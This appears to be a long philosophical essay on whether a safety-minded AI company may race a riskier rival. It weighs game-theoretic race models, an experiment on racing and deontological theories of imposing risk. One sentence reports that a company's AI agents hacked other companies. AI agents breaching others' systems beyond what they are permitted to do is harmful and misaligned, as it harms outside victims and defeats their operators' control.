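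These results depend on two of Tan's assumptions. The first is that the game ends when somebody deploys, so Careful always stops Rival by deploying first. If Rival would build anyway, going first raises total risk from 20% to 26.4%, and the premium of 0.12D becomes a penalty of 0.064D. The second is that a player who waits does nothing to reduce the shared danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that second assumption and get a very different answer. In their model, two firms are in danger only while the more advanced one is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. If the leader pauses, the threshold can catch up, which protects both firms. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because even a purely selfish firm does better by holding back.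 In a middle range, either racing or holding back can sustain itself.

If Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide, Rival might slow down without any help from Careful, but only if it recognised a 20% chance of its own destruction and the firms could watch each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can then gain a longer lead before anyone responds.

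In the middle range, much depends on what each side expects, which is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main point about racing between states. They argue that, given the danger of the race and the doubtful value of winning it, racing is worthwhile only if the other side races. Advocates of racing instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, a state that starts to race gives its opponent a reason to do the same, so acting on the prediction that the opponent would race anyway may make it come true. They take no position on what to do about an opponent who is certain to race. Rendall and colleagues add that, as of this October, China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

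Premise 1 is more secure when Careful's rival is another American company than when it is China. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition saying that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up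 to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The preregistered hypotheses failed. Unsafe choices were no more common with a maximum risk of 60% than with 90%, and players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when they were falling behind or their opponent had just made one. They were more likely to switch to safety after their opponent had played safe.

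Careful could cite that last result, since it suggests that visible caution can spread. But if Careful got ahead, Rival would be behind, and players took more risks when they were behind. Winners had also made more unsafe choices on average than losers, so caution may lower q. These results don't measure the effect of entry, because every player had an opponent from the start. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas Rival's catastrophe would kill everyone, including Careful's staff.

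### The race to the top as a factual claim

Amodei's "Race to the Top" amounts to a prediction that r′ will be *lower* than r, because rivals will copy a careful company's methods or have to follow rules it helped bring about. Rival might adopt Careful's safety tests, which would lower r′, but also rush to catch up, which would raise it. The value of r′ depends on the net effect.

Building could, in principle, lower total risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition need not reduce safety, since liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can push developers toward it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will bring considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. For example, a chatbot that gives customers false information embarrasses the company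 that runs it. But the same paper argues that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to prevent rare catastrophes, and Careful's argument depends on that kind of safety.

The events of 2026 offer some support for Amodei. According to Axios, Anthropic in June became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. By late July, Altman was telling reporters that development needed to be paced, and he said OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' petition. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk all voiced support after Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

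It is hard to credit Anthropic's example with much of this. On July 21 OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." Alarm at the breach would explain his change of tone at least as well as Anthropic's good conduct would. The support has also consisted mostly of statements so far. In late September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

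He also finds that safety improvements can lead labs to race faster, which offsets part of the gain. When safety research in his model becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. But greater safety makes speed less risky, so the labs speed up and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. If Careful published a technique that would cut Rival's risk from 20% to 16%, and Rival responded in the same way, the risk would end up slightly above 17%, which still favours Careful.

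Careful may not need to be in front, though, since labs could coordinate on safety research instead, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes. To defend building at the frontier, Careful has to show that the influence it gains *from leading* lowers Rival's risk by more than its lead raises that risk.

### What nobody can measure

The easiest quantity in the formula to estimate is q, since outsiders can compare models, budgets and computing power. Estimating c is harder because nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to work out a rate. Lifland expects that contested judgement calls about which models are too dangerous will be unavoidable because of the current state of risk assessment. This is a problem even for a government inspector with no stake in the answer, and it is worse for a developer judging itself.

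The race effect is harder still to estimate, because Careful either enters or stays out, so nobody can observe both r and r′. One could look for indirect evidence, such as whether Rival shortened its safety testing after Careful released a strong model, but Rival might have had other reasons. There are no cases from which to estimate s, because nobody has yet built the kind of system that is meant to stop the others.

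Small errors in these numbers can change the answer. If Rival's risk is 28%, Careful makes people safer if its own risk is 8% but makes no difference if it is 12%, and no existing test of an AI system can tell those apart. Careful's managers could sincerely estimate total risk at 14%. A critic with the same information, who thought that Careful would win but that Rival would build anyway, could just as sincerely estimate it at 26.4%.

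## Why a constraint may forbid minimising violations

Suppose Careful's entry would cut total risk from 20% to 14%. The argument still depends on premise 3. Some philosophers who accept a constraint on killing deny that exposing people to a serious chance of death also violates their rights. If it does, Careful would be proposing a minimising violation, because it would violate everyone's right not to be endangered in order to reduce the overall danger.

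In the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks how anyone could object to violating a right when doing so would prevent more violations. A person who refuses presumably does so because she cares about rights, which makes it puzzling that she would let more violations occur. A utilitarian of rights does not face this puzzle, because he would commit the violation himself.

Nozick prefers constraints because he accepts the Kantian principle that nobody may sacrifice or use a person for other people's ends without his consent. The Essential Scholars guide to Nozick (2022) traces this principle to our capacity to form a plan for our lives and act on it, which Nozick thought gave a life meaning. He also thought that adding up gains and losses across people overlooks that each of them has only one life. Portmore (2021) gives an example in *Consequentializing Constraints*. Suppose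 I inflict a severe ten-minute headache on Juan to spare five other people a mild ten-minute headache each. I prevent fifty minutes of pain in total, but none of the five would have had a fifty-minute headache, and Juan's pain is worse than anything they would have felt.

The example helps less when the harms are equal. If five people are about to be murdered, nobody will lose five lives, but each of the five will lose as much as the person whose death could save them. That people are separate doesn't explain why his loss should be decisive. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson makes a related complaint that Nozick's chapter moves from "to some extent" to "entirely." One could agree that there are limits to what we may do to one person for the sake of others and still think that some trades are acceptable. Nozick left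 open whether his constraints hold in a catastrophe.

### Scheffler's charge

In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) turned Nozick's question into a challenge by asking how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act when the act would reduce the number of equally objectionable acts and make no other moral difference. His challenge rests on what he calls maximising rationality. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational, other things being equal, to take that option. People reason like this about money, health and catching trains, so Scheffler denies that he has simply assumed consequentialism. He thinks this way of reasoning is why consequentialism troubles even people who reject it.

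Philippa Foot had tried to show that there was no paradox. She thought that talk of better and worse states of affairs has its place within the virtue of benevolence. If you can rescue either a small group or a large one, a benevolent person would save the large one. But justice rules out some acts before benevolence applies, and Foot thought it then made no clear sense to ask whether the forbidden act and its results would add up to a better state of affairs. So on her view, the deontologist isn't choosing a worse outcome over a better one.

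Scheffler replies that we do understand the comparison, since people who face a moral dilemma often say that violating somebody's rights would produce better results. He can also state the puzzle without ranking whole states of affairs. He needs only the thought that fewer violations will occur if I act, and that it would be preferable if none occurred. Careful's case supports his first point, because its managers know what they mean when they say that a 14% chance of everyone's dying is better than a 20% chance.

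### A constraint without a goal

*In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (Lippert-Rasmussen 1999) offers a better way to deny the paradox. Scheffler's principle applies to someone who has accepted a goal, and the paper argues that a believer in constraints need not have accepted one. "Do not harm innocent people" doesn't require you to minimise the number of innocent people harmed, or even the number *you* harm, just as the rule against stealing doesn't require you to minimise your own thefts. You may want fewer violations, perhaps because fewer people would then suffer. But that goal doesn't come from the constraint, so you aren't failing to achieve the constraint's own aim when you obey it.

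If that is right, the purpose of "do not endanger people" is not to make the world less dangerous, and opponents of Careful's plan can appeal to the rule without contradicting themselves. But they haven't yet given Careful's managers much reason to reject the plan. Those managers presumably want people to live, and they will ask why a rule about their own conduct should matter more than making everybody 6 points safer.

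Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, gives these two complaints different names. The rationality paradox, which is Scheffler's, is that if harming people is wrong, it seems irrational not to minimise it. One can escape this by basing constraints on something other than the amount of harm, but that leads to the value paradox, that it seems callous to be concerned with anything else when so many people face the same kind of harm. Bruns thinks earlier defences of constraints failed because they dealt only with the first paradox. Denying that constraints set a goal also deals only with the first, so a defender must still explain why it is so important not to commit the violation oneself.

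### The agent's own acts

One traditional answer is that my acts matter specially in my deliberations because they are mine. Portmore credits Bernard Williams with the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own actions but not for those of others. Much of ordinary morality works this way. I am responsible for keeping my promises but not my neighbour's, though I might be pleased if he kept them. In the same way, Careful's managers would be responsible for Careful's 4 points of risk, and Rival's managers would be responsible for stopping Rival.

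The usual objection is that this is a concern with keeping one's own hands clean. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, illustrates it with a case in which you have deliberately injured a patient, who will die without your help. Someone else has injured two other patients in the same way, and you can treat either your own victim or the other two. If it is especially bad, from your point of view, for you to become a killer, it seems you should save your own victim and let the other two die, which Emet finds self-centred.

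He adds that we don't treat our own good deeds as more important than other people's. If a stranger would help John slightly better than you would, and you insisted on helping him yourself, you would look like a "glory-monger." He asks why a person's own wrongdoing should then matter so much more to her than other people's. The difference would have to be huge, because constraints usually hold even when breaking one would prevent five or fifty violations.

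A manager at an AI company could have either kind of self-regard. One might keep Careful out of the race so that, if everyone dies, it won't have been her fault. Another might enter because she wants to be the one who saves humanity. We can't tell from either motive whether entry is permissible, but a view is hard to defend if the only reason it can give for staying out is the first manager's.

### The status of the victim

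Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel look to the victim instead. They think people are inviolable, meaning there are things nobody may do to them even to prevent more such acts. If it were permissible to kill one person to stop five murders, then it would be permissible to kill anyone for that purpose, including each of the five. If someone may kill to uphold the right not to be killed, that right is weaker than she thought. If she refuses, more people die, but they are killed wrongly, by people who had no permission to kill them.

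On this explanation, the protagonist holds back because of the status of the person in front of her, not to protect her own moral purity. If endangering people violates that status, Careful may not enter, and neither the danger from Rival nor Careful's good intention changes that.

Nagel acknowledges that people may face a greater risk of harm if they are inviolable. Lippert-Rasmussen quotes him as saying that the value of having this status must be able to outweigh "some increase in the empirical probability" of suffering the harm. In Careful's case that increase is 6 percentage points, and in return every person alive would keep the status of someone whom Careful may not endanger. It's not obvious that people would think this status worth the added risk.

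Inviolability may also not be the only status worth having. Emet mentions Shelly Kagan's suggestion that what matters about persons might be that they are *unignorable*. The five victims could complain that a morality that forbids killing one person to save them treats them as less worth saving. They matter as much as the sixth person, and they have strong reason to want protection from murder. A defender of inviolability has to explain why what others may do to us counts for more than what they must do to help us.

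Lippert-Rasmussen's other objection is that even if it would be better for us to have a certain status, it doesn't follow that we have it. Kamm holds that if we are inviolable, the world is in a sense a better place, since it contains more important creatures, and Nagel argues similarly. Inviolability may also not extend to everyone, since Kamm suggests that it may depend on having a rational will, which one-year-olds may lack. Careful's system would endanger babies along with everyone else, so a constraint that left them out would be a strange basis for objecting to it.

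Bruns defends a stronger version of Kamm's view, which gives our moral standing priority over what might happen to us. In one sense this answers the value paradox, because it means we should care more about our moral standing than about the number of deaths. But someone who thinks the deaths matter more will not think Bruns has resolved the paradox, and he concedes that he does not expect to convert a radical utilitarian.

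### What the agent owes her victims

Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends an answer that combines parts of the last two. It starts from the agent, but what matters is her relation to the people she would harm. Steuwer argues that this avoids the charge of excessive self-concern.

Debts roughly illustrate how such a relation might work. If I owe you ten pounds, I can't settle the debt by making two other people repay their own debts. More debts would get paid that way, but you would still be without your money and could still complain to me. Likewise, each person may have a claim against Careful that it not endanger her, and a separate claim against Rival. Careful doesn't honour the claim against itself by making Rival's violation less likely. A manager who stays out for this reason need not be thinking about her own record, just as I can repay you without thinking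 about my own honesty.

But the people Rival threatens may have a claim on Careful too. If Careful could stop Rival without endangering anyone, it surely ought to, partly because those people need its help. So the relational view must explain why a claim not to be endangered defeats a claim to be protected, even when the protection is worth more.

One possible explanation is "normative inertia", the idea that changing course is generally harder to justify than staying on track. Henning (2025) uses it to defend the rule against killing one person to save another. Earlier philosophers had proposed the idea, but Henning thinks they failed to explain convincingly why morality should work that way. Inertia might count against Careful joining the race. Its implications are less clear for a company already in the race, since stopping would be the change of course.

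### Turning constraints into aims

Portmore accepts that what we should do depends on what we should aim at, and he assigns people aims that lead them to respect constraints. Philosophers call this *consequentialising*, which means building whatever matters in a non-consequentialist theory into the ranking of outcomes.

The ranking has to differ from person to person. Emet explains why with two potential killers, John and George. John may not kill one person to stop George from killing two, so John's killing one must rank as worse than George's killing two. But George may not kill one to stop John from killing two, so George's killing one must rank as worse than John's killing two. A single ranking that included both judgements would be circular, because two killings by either man are also worse than one killing by him. To avoid the circle, we can say that from each man's standpoint, his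 own killing one person is worse than the other man's killing two.

Portmore's principle is that an act is permissible if and only if the agent has no alternative whose prospect she ought to prefer. A prospect is the range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Careful can therefore apply the principle without knowing whether its system will kill anyone. Careful ought to want total risk to be low, but it also ought to want to avoid imposing risk itself. If the second aim is important enough, Careful must not build the system.

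Portmore thinks his approach is simpler than Nozick's. Even a believer in side constraints should accept that we have aims such as saving lives and keeping promises. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should regret breaking it at all. Once we have those aims and a duty to pursue them, Portmore sees no need for a separate set of prohibitions.

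Portmore uses a case about poison to answer the charge that people who respect constraints only want to keep their own hands clean. You have given Valentino two cubic centimetres of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily one each. You then obtain two cubic centimetres of antidote, enough to save either Valentino or the other two. Portmore says you may save the two, even though this makes you Valentino's murderer. On his view, the aim is to refrain from treating anyone as a mere means. You have already treated Valentino that way and can't change that, but you can still reduce the number of deaths. Someone who wanted only a cleaner record would save Valentino.

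What Portmore gives up is the idea that a person's worth can't be traded for anything. He doesn't regret it, because he thinks the idea would forbid killing in self-defence. On his view you ought to commit one murder if it is the only way to prevent, say, hundreds of murders by others. Careful's rate of two and a half to one is nowhere near that. But its plan would also mean 480 million fewer deaths on average, and Portmore's figures, which concern a single murder, don't show whether we should look at the rate or the total. (His own constraint is also on treating people as mere means, and Careful's plan doesn't require anyone to be harmed.)

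So a developer could accept everything Portmore says and still argue about the weights, which it could not do under a constraint of Nozick's kind. Emet doubts that the weights make sense. If an outcome is worse from my standpoint, I should presumably have more reason to oppose it, and he can't see why I should disapprove more of my murdering John than of George's murdering him.

### When the later violations are one's own

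In most of these cases somebody else is about to do the greater harm. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, points out that moral rules can be relative to the agent, to the moment of action and to the person affected. These correspond to three excuses a developer might give: that Rival will otherwise do something worse, that the developer itself will otherwise do something worse later, or that the people it endangers would otherwise be in greater danger.

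A case from Kamm tests the second excuse. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and he can now save them only by shooting a sixth person and placing the body over the bomb. It seems clear that he may not. But if a constraint were meant to minimise the number of people he kills, he should shoot, since he would then have killed one person instead of five. This is a standard objection to agent-based views. Inviolability easily explains why he may not shoot, because the sixth person's status doesn't depend on who planted the bomb. Steuwer says the relational view can also explain why we may not minimise our own violations. Portmore answers as he did about the poison, that the man has already wronged the five and shooting the sixth would be a new wrong.

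Promises seem to work differently. In an example Portmore takes from Lopez and colleagues, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but can help only Mark or both of the others. He should break his promise to Mark. But if David had made the promises to Bill and Frank, Joe should keep his promise to Mark, even if breaking it would enable David to keep both of his. Portmore concludes that it matters whose promises they are, and that inviolability can't explain this. A critic could reply that in the first case Joe breaks a promise whatever he does, whereas the man with the bomb can leave the sixth person alone.

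Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, goes further than Portmore. He agrees that I may not kill an innocent person to stop *you* from killing five. But he argues that I have a duty to violate fewer rights now if that is necessary to prevent myself from violating more, equally stringent rights later. In his view, this follows from widely accepted requirements of consistency over time. The idea is appealing because if I had to make all my choices at once, and some violation was unavoidable, I would choose one over five. It would be odd if spreading the same choices over a week reversed the answer.

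Suppose Careful appeals to such a duty, arguing that selling a risky system this year will pay for safety research, without which next year's system would be much more dangerous. The sale isn't "necessary", because Careful could also decide not to build next year's system. Portmore makes this point about individuals. If you could avoid both wronging someone today and wronging two people tomorrow, you should refrain today, because that is part of the best course open to you. A prediction that you will behave badly tomorrow doesn't change this.

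The excuse is more serious if the later harm is already out of Careful's control. Suppose Careful released a system last year that it can't recall, and only a new, risky system could contain it. Careful is then like the man with the bomb. A manager who only wanted Careful to cause as little harm as possible over its lifetime would build the new system. Inviolability would rule it out, and so would Steuwer's view and a constraint that sets no goal, if each new risk counts as a new violation. Portmore would weigh the new risk against the harm from the old system.

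Hammerton thinks cases like these show that once deontologists specify the form of their constraints, their theory has one of three problems: it turns out to be a version of agent-relative consequentialism, it gives no clear instruction where common sense requires one, or it includes an implausible principle against adding up harms. Joe's situation gives some idea of the second problem, since he would violate a flat ban on breaking promises whatever he did.

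The remaining excuse is that the people Careful endangers are the same people it protects. This weakens the victim-based answers most, because nobody would then be sacrificed for anyone else, and a person with a claim against Careful might choose to waive it. It doesn't affect the agent-based answer, because Careful would still be causing the 4 points of risk.

### What bystanders should hope for

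In *The Cost of Constraints*, Richard Yetter Chappell raises a newer puzzle about constraints, which concerns onlookers. He returns to the protagonist who could stop five murders by committing one, and compares four outcomes.

- *Five Killings*: the protagonist does nothing.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five*: he kills the sixth person and the plan works.
- *Failed Prevention*: he kills the sixth person but the plan fails, so all six die.
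- *Six Killings*: he doesn't care about the five, and murders the sixth person for fun.

Chappell reasons that if it would be wrong to kill the one, the protagonist should prefer Five Killings over One Killing to Prevent Five. He thinks bystanders should generally share that preference, a principle he takes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who accepts constraints. But everyone should also *vastly* prefer One Killing to Prevent Five over Failed Prevention, because five more people die when the plan fails and nobody benefits. And Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since a killer who meant well is no worse than one who killed for fun.

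These preferences are inconsistent. Six Killings is worse than Five Killings by one murder. One Killing to Prevent Five has to lie between them, yet the gap between success and failure is supposed to be much bigger than one murder. NTU's *Preference and Prevention* (2022), the announcement of a talk on the argument, states the conclusion that someone who believes in constraints can't think it very important whether the attempt succeeds.

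The same thing happens with Careful. Suppose Careful is certain to finish first. The total risk is 20% if Careful stays out, 8% if its system stops Rival, and 26.4% if Rival builds anyway. Someone who thinks we should all hope that Careful stays out must rank staying out above a successful entry, despite the higher risk. But a failed entry adds only 6.4 points to the risk, and a well-meant danger is presumably no worse than a reckless one of the same size, so failure is presumably at most 6.4 points worse than staying out. Success would have to rank between the two, although it is 18.4 points less risky than failure.

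Setiya argues that, ethically, "the damage has been done" once somebody is under a threat that only a wrongful killing can remove, and that the protagonist makes a bad situation worse by killing the sixth person. Chappell replies that this makes it oddly unimportant whether the five survive. It would be even odder to conclude that, because Rival has already endangered eight billion people, little would be gained if Careful rescued them.

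A believer in constraints can avoid the argument by denying that bystanders should share the protagonist's preferences. A reader of Chappell's first version, *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), suggested that deontologists could prefer *that* fewer killings happen while never preferring *to* kill. Portmore's theory also allows this, because it gives different people different aims. The public could rightly hope that Careful enters even if Careful has a duty not to.

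That combination isn't absurd, since one can be glad that a source broke a promise of secrecy and still think she shouldn't have. But Chappell asks why the protagonist should care about wrongness if everyone else has good reason to want him to act wrongly. In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, he imagines a newspaper reporting that somebody has really had to choose between letting five people die and killing one to save them. He asks what you should hope, before reading on, that the person did. In the killing cases, a bystander who hopes for fewer deaths is hoping that someone else will be killed to save the others. A reader who learned that Careful was about to decide whether to enter would herself be one of the people it might kill, and she would still be safer if it entered.

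## From killing to risking: are constraints on imposing danger agent-relative?

Someone who kills one person to stop five murders knows that he is killing. Careful's managers would not know that entering the race would kill anyone, because there is a 96% chance that Careful's system kills nobody. A constraint on killing applies to their decision only if it also covers acts that merely might kill.

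A constraint against imposing risks can't cover all of them, or nobody could drive. Nozick asks in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* how small a chance of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them, and Sven Ove Hansson argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) that the answer can't be "any chance". Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives a milder example than driving, in which a man's toaster could conceivably start a fire that kills his neighbour.

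The constraint also cannot ignore small chances. Suppose a man picks a revolver at random from an enormous pile in which only one gun is loaded, with a single bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. If the pile is large enough, he is less likely to kill his neighbour this way than by making toast. Yet Smith thinks anyone would be entitled to stop him by force, even though nobody may use force to stop him making toast.

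Nozick thought the difference was that driving, mining and running trains are valuable to society and normal parts of life, while Russian roulette is neither. Smith doubts this. Making toast would be just as acceptable if hardly anybody owned a toaster, and playing Russian roulette on strangers would not become acceptable if it became a tradition. If being normal were what mattered, AI developers could make their work more permissible just by getting everyone used to it.

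### A limit on the probability

The simplest rule about chances is that an act breaks the constraint if its probability of killing is above some limit. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed such a limit for AI, the "Faust parameter", which is the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in order to continue AI development. In 2023 Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that humanity faces plenty of other dangers and AI might save us from them. Häggström says only that his own is far below the present risk. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they have failed to do so.

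Careful's 4 percentage points of risk are twice Aaronson's figure, so a 2% limit on what each developer may impose would keep Careful out. A 5% limit would let it in, but if Careful then finished first, switching its system on would carry an 8% chance of catastrophe, and the same limit would forbid it to use what it had built. Aaronson also probably didn't mean a limit on each developer. He was asking whether AI development as a whole should go on, so 2% looks more like a limit on total risk, which exceeds 2% whatever Careful does.

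Häggström's main worry about such a number is repetition. Someone who accepts a 2% risk for one release will presumably accept it for the next, and for every release by every other company. If the risks are independent, humanity survives *n* releases with a probability of 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3%, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not even though no single release went over the limit. To keep the combined risk from all 35 down to 2%, each would have to stay below about one in 1,700.

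The risks may not be independent, since a version that behaves well is some evidence about the next one. The limit could apply to the whole series instead of to each version, but then it is unclear whose versions count. If each company gets its own 2%, the danger still grows with the number of companies. If all companies share a single 2%, what Careful may do depends on how much of it Rival has already used. The limit is then an agent-neutral rule about total risk, and a developer who accepted it would have to ask how its own entry changes that total.

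A version of this problem is a known objection to moral absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) gives the absolutist three options. She can forbid every act that has any chance of breaking an absolute rule, which rules out nearly everything. She can forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but hardly any are. Or she can set a limit on acceptable risk, and then there will be pairs of acts that she permits separately but forbids together. Huemer illustrates this with courts, where a judge may convict when the evidence is strong enough, but a system that convicts thousands of people on such evidence is virtually certain to punish some who are innocent.

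*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, 2006) gives the best-known case. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may shoot a murderer but never an innocent person, and you can't tell which they are. Suppose the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person is 5%, and each skier is 4% likely to be innocent. Each shooting is then permissible on its own, but you may not shoot both, because the chance of killing an innocent person would be about 7.8%.

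Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, replies that the absolutist should judge each choice separately rather than add them up. He thinks this fits the rest of her view, because she already judges choices separately when she holds that you may not tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. Tarsney admits that the reply has a serious drawback. If one bullet could hit both skiers and you couldn't shoot them separately, you would face a single choice that exceeds the limit, so you may kill both only if you could also kill just one. For AI, his reply removes the only protection against 35 releases at 2% each. Even Careful's 4 points could pass under a 3% limit if it could split them into two releases of 2%.

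It is also hard to see what could justify any particular limit. Nozick pointed out that people who believe in rights think stealing a penny violates them, so they have no minimum size of harm from which to derive a minimum probability. Tarsney does derive a number. Suppose he may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a game. If the probability that he promised is at least one half, helping her is at least as likely as going to the game to meet any standard he sets. Below one half, this is no longer true. But a limit of one half wouldn't stop Careful from building, and Tarsney concedes that it looks far too lax for serious wrongs, since a judge can't ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. He offers it as a minimum that deontologists may want to tighten.

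Smith's own solution keeps a limit on risk but defines risk differently. He thinks that "risk" has a second sense, in which an outcome is risky if it would need no special explanation. Nobody would wonder how the man with the revolver could have killed his neighbour, but if the man with the toaster did so, everyone would ask about the wiring and the smoke alarm. Careful looks more like the man with the revolver if its estimate is 8% because nobody knows how to make such a system safe, since a disaster would then need little further explanation. A company that had good grounds for thinking its system safe, and gave the 8% figure only to allow for undiscovered faults, could say it was more like the man with the toaster.

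This measure is awkward for the preemption argument, though. In Smith's second sense, adding revolvers to the pile doesn't lower the risk, and a drop from 20% to 14% might not either. Smith accepts both senses and thinks more revolvers may make the game less bad, so he could still see some value in the 6-point drop.

### A penalty in proportion to the chance

One could count every risk against an act in proportion to its probability, instead of setting a threshold. David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, holds that even the slightest risk infringes somebody's right, but strong enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, if I suddenly fall ill and have no time to ask, I may take the medicine I need from your supply, even though this infringes your rights.

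McCarthy's approach copes with a case that defeats a limit. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour has a one in a thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one in a million chance. A limit set between those two numbers would forbid the pond and permit the river, although the chance that the river harms somebody is close to two in three. A proportional penalty counts a million small infringements against one larger one, and the river comes out worse. (Careful's risk isn't spread out like this. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that someone dies is the same 4% that each person faces.)

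To apply the penalty to Careful, suppose that a death Careful causes weighs *w* times as much in its deliberations as a death Rival causes. Entering adds 4 points of risk from Careful and removes 10 from Rival, so entering is wrong if

4*w* > 10,

which means if *w* is above 2.5. Someone who thinks it makes no difference who causes a death has a *w* of 1 and should tell Careful to enter. Someone who would refuse to kill one person to prevent five murders has a *w* of more than 5, at least for murder, and if the same weight carries over to risk, Careful must stay out. The size of the risks drops out of the sum. If Careful added 0.004 points and removed 0.01, the answer would be the same, so Careful can't excuse itself by pointing out that its risk is small.

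Smith objects that this devalues rights, because making toast would infringe the neighbours' rights and wanting toast would be enough to justify it. The approach is also unavailable to anyone who thinks the constraint on killing is absolute. An infinite penalty multiplied by one in a billion is still infinite, so nobody would be allowed to make toast. Tarsney thinks that making the penalty finite gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

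*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023), which proposes building absolute constraints into AI systems, avoids the infinity by having the agent round the number of killings it expects from an act. A drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so ordinary benefits can justify it. Any act that doesn't round to zero breaches the constraint, and no amount of good consequences outweighs the breach. Because the agent rounds the expected number of killings rather than the probability, a small chance of killing billions weighs far more than the same chance of killing one person. To address the worry about splitting a risk into pieces, Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as an agent takes on more risk.

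Careful's expected number of killings is 320 million if it builds and zero if it stays out. Even rounded to the nearest hundred million, the first figure is 300 million. If Careful had an absolute duty not to kill, but no equally absolute duty to prevent killing, it would have to stay out. Barrington's rule therefore has the same structure as Nozick's constraint but still permits driving.

### A verdict after the fact

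One could also say that the constraint forbids only killing, so Careful violates it only if Careful kills someone. In Hansson's example, a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy lorry unless engineers reinforce it. They don't bother, and the bridge holds. If only the outcome matters, they made the right decision, which hardly anyone would accept.

By this standard, Careful would break the constraint in 4 cases out of 100, and nobody would survive those cases to say so. Anyone who ever judged Careful's own system would therefore conclude that Careful had kept the constraint, however reckless Careful had been.

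Häggström recalls a real decision of this kind. Before the first test of a nuclear bomb in 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but still described further work as "highly desirable." The test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense there was never any danger. But the people in charge didn't know that, and we would praise or blame them based on what they knew.

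Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" gives the actual outcome a smaller role. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman 2006) discusses her example, in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson says that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. If both are true, a catastrophe would show that Careful had done something it ought not to have done, but not that it had been wrong to enter. Careful's managers also can't know the outcome when they decide, so they need a rule about chances rather than a verdict after the fact.

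### What is wrong with endangering someone

A limit or a penalty can apply to Careful's own 4 points or to the total. Which is right depends on why it is wrong to endanger people. Philosophers study this using cases of pure risk, in which no harm follows. In Bowen's *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022), Shooter plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, Target. The gun doesn't fire, Target never notices, and Shooter never does it again. Shooter has clearly done something wrong, but Target seems no worse off.

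John Oberdiek thinks that Target *is* worse off. On his account, as Bowen presents it, a risk closes off options that would otherwise be safe, and so leaves a person less free to shape her own life. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps on the trap, people have lost the option of walking there safely.

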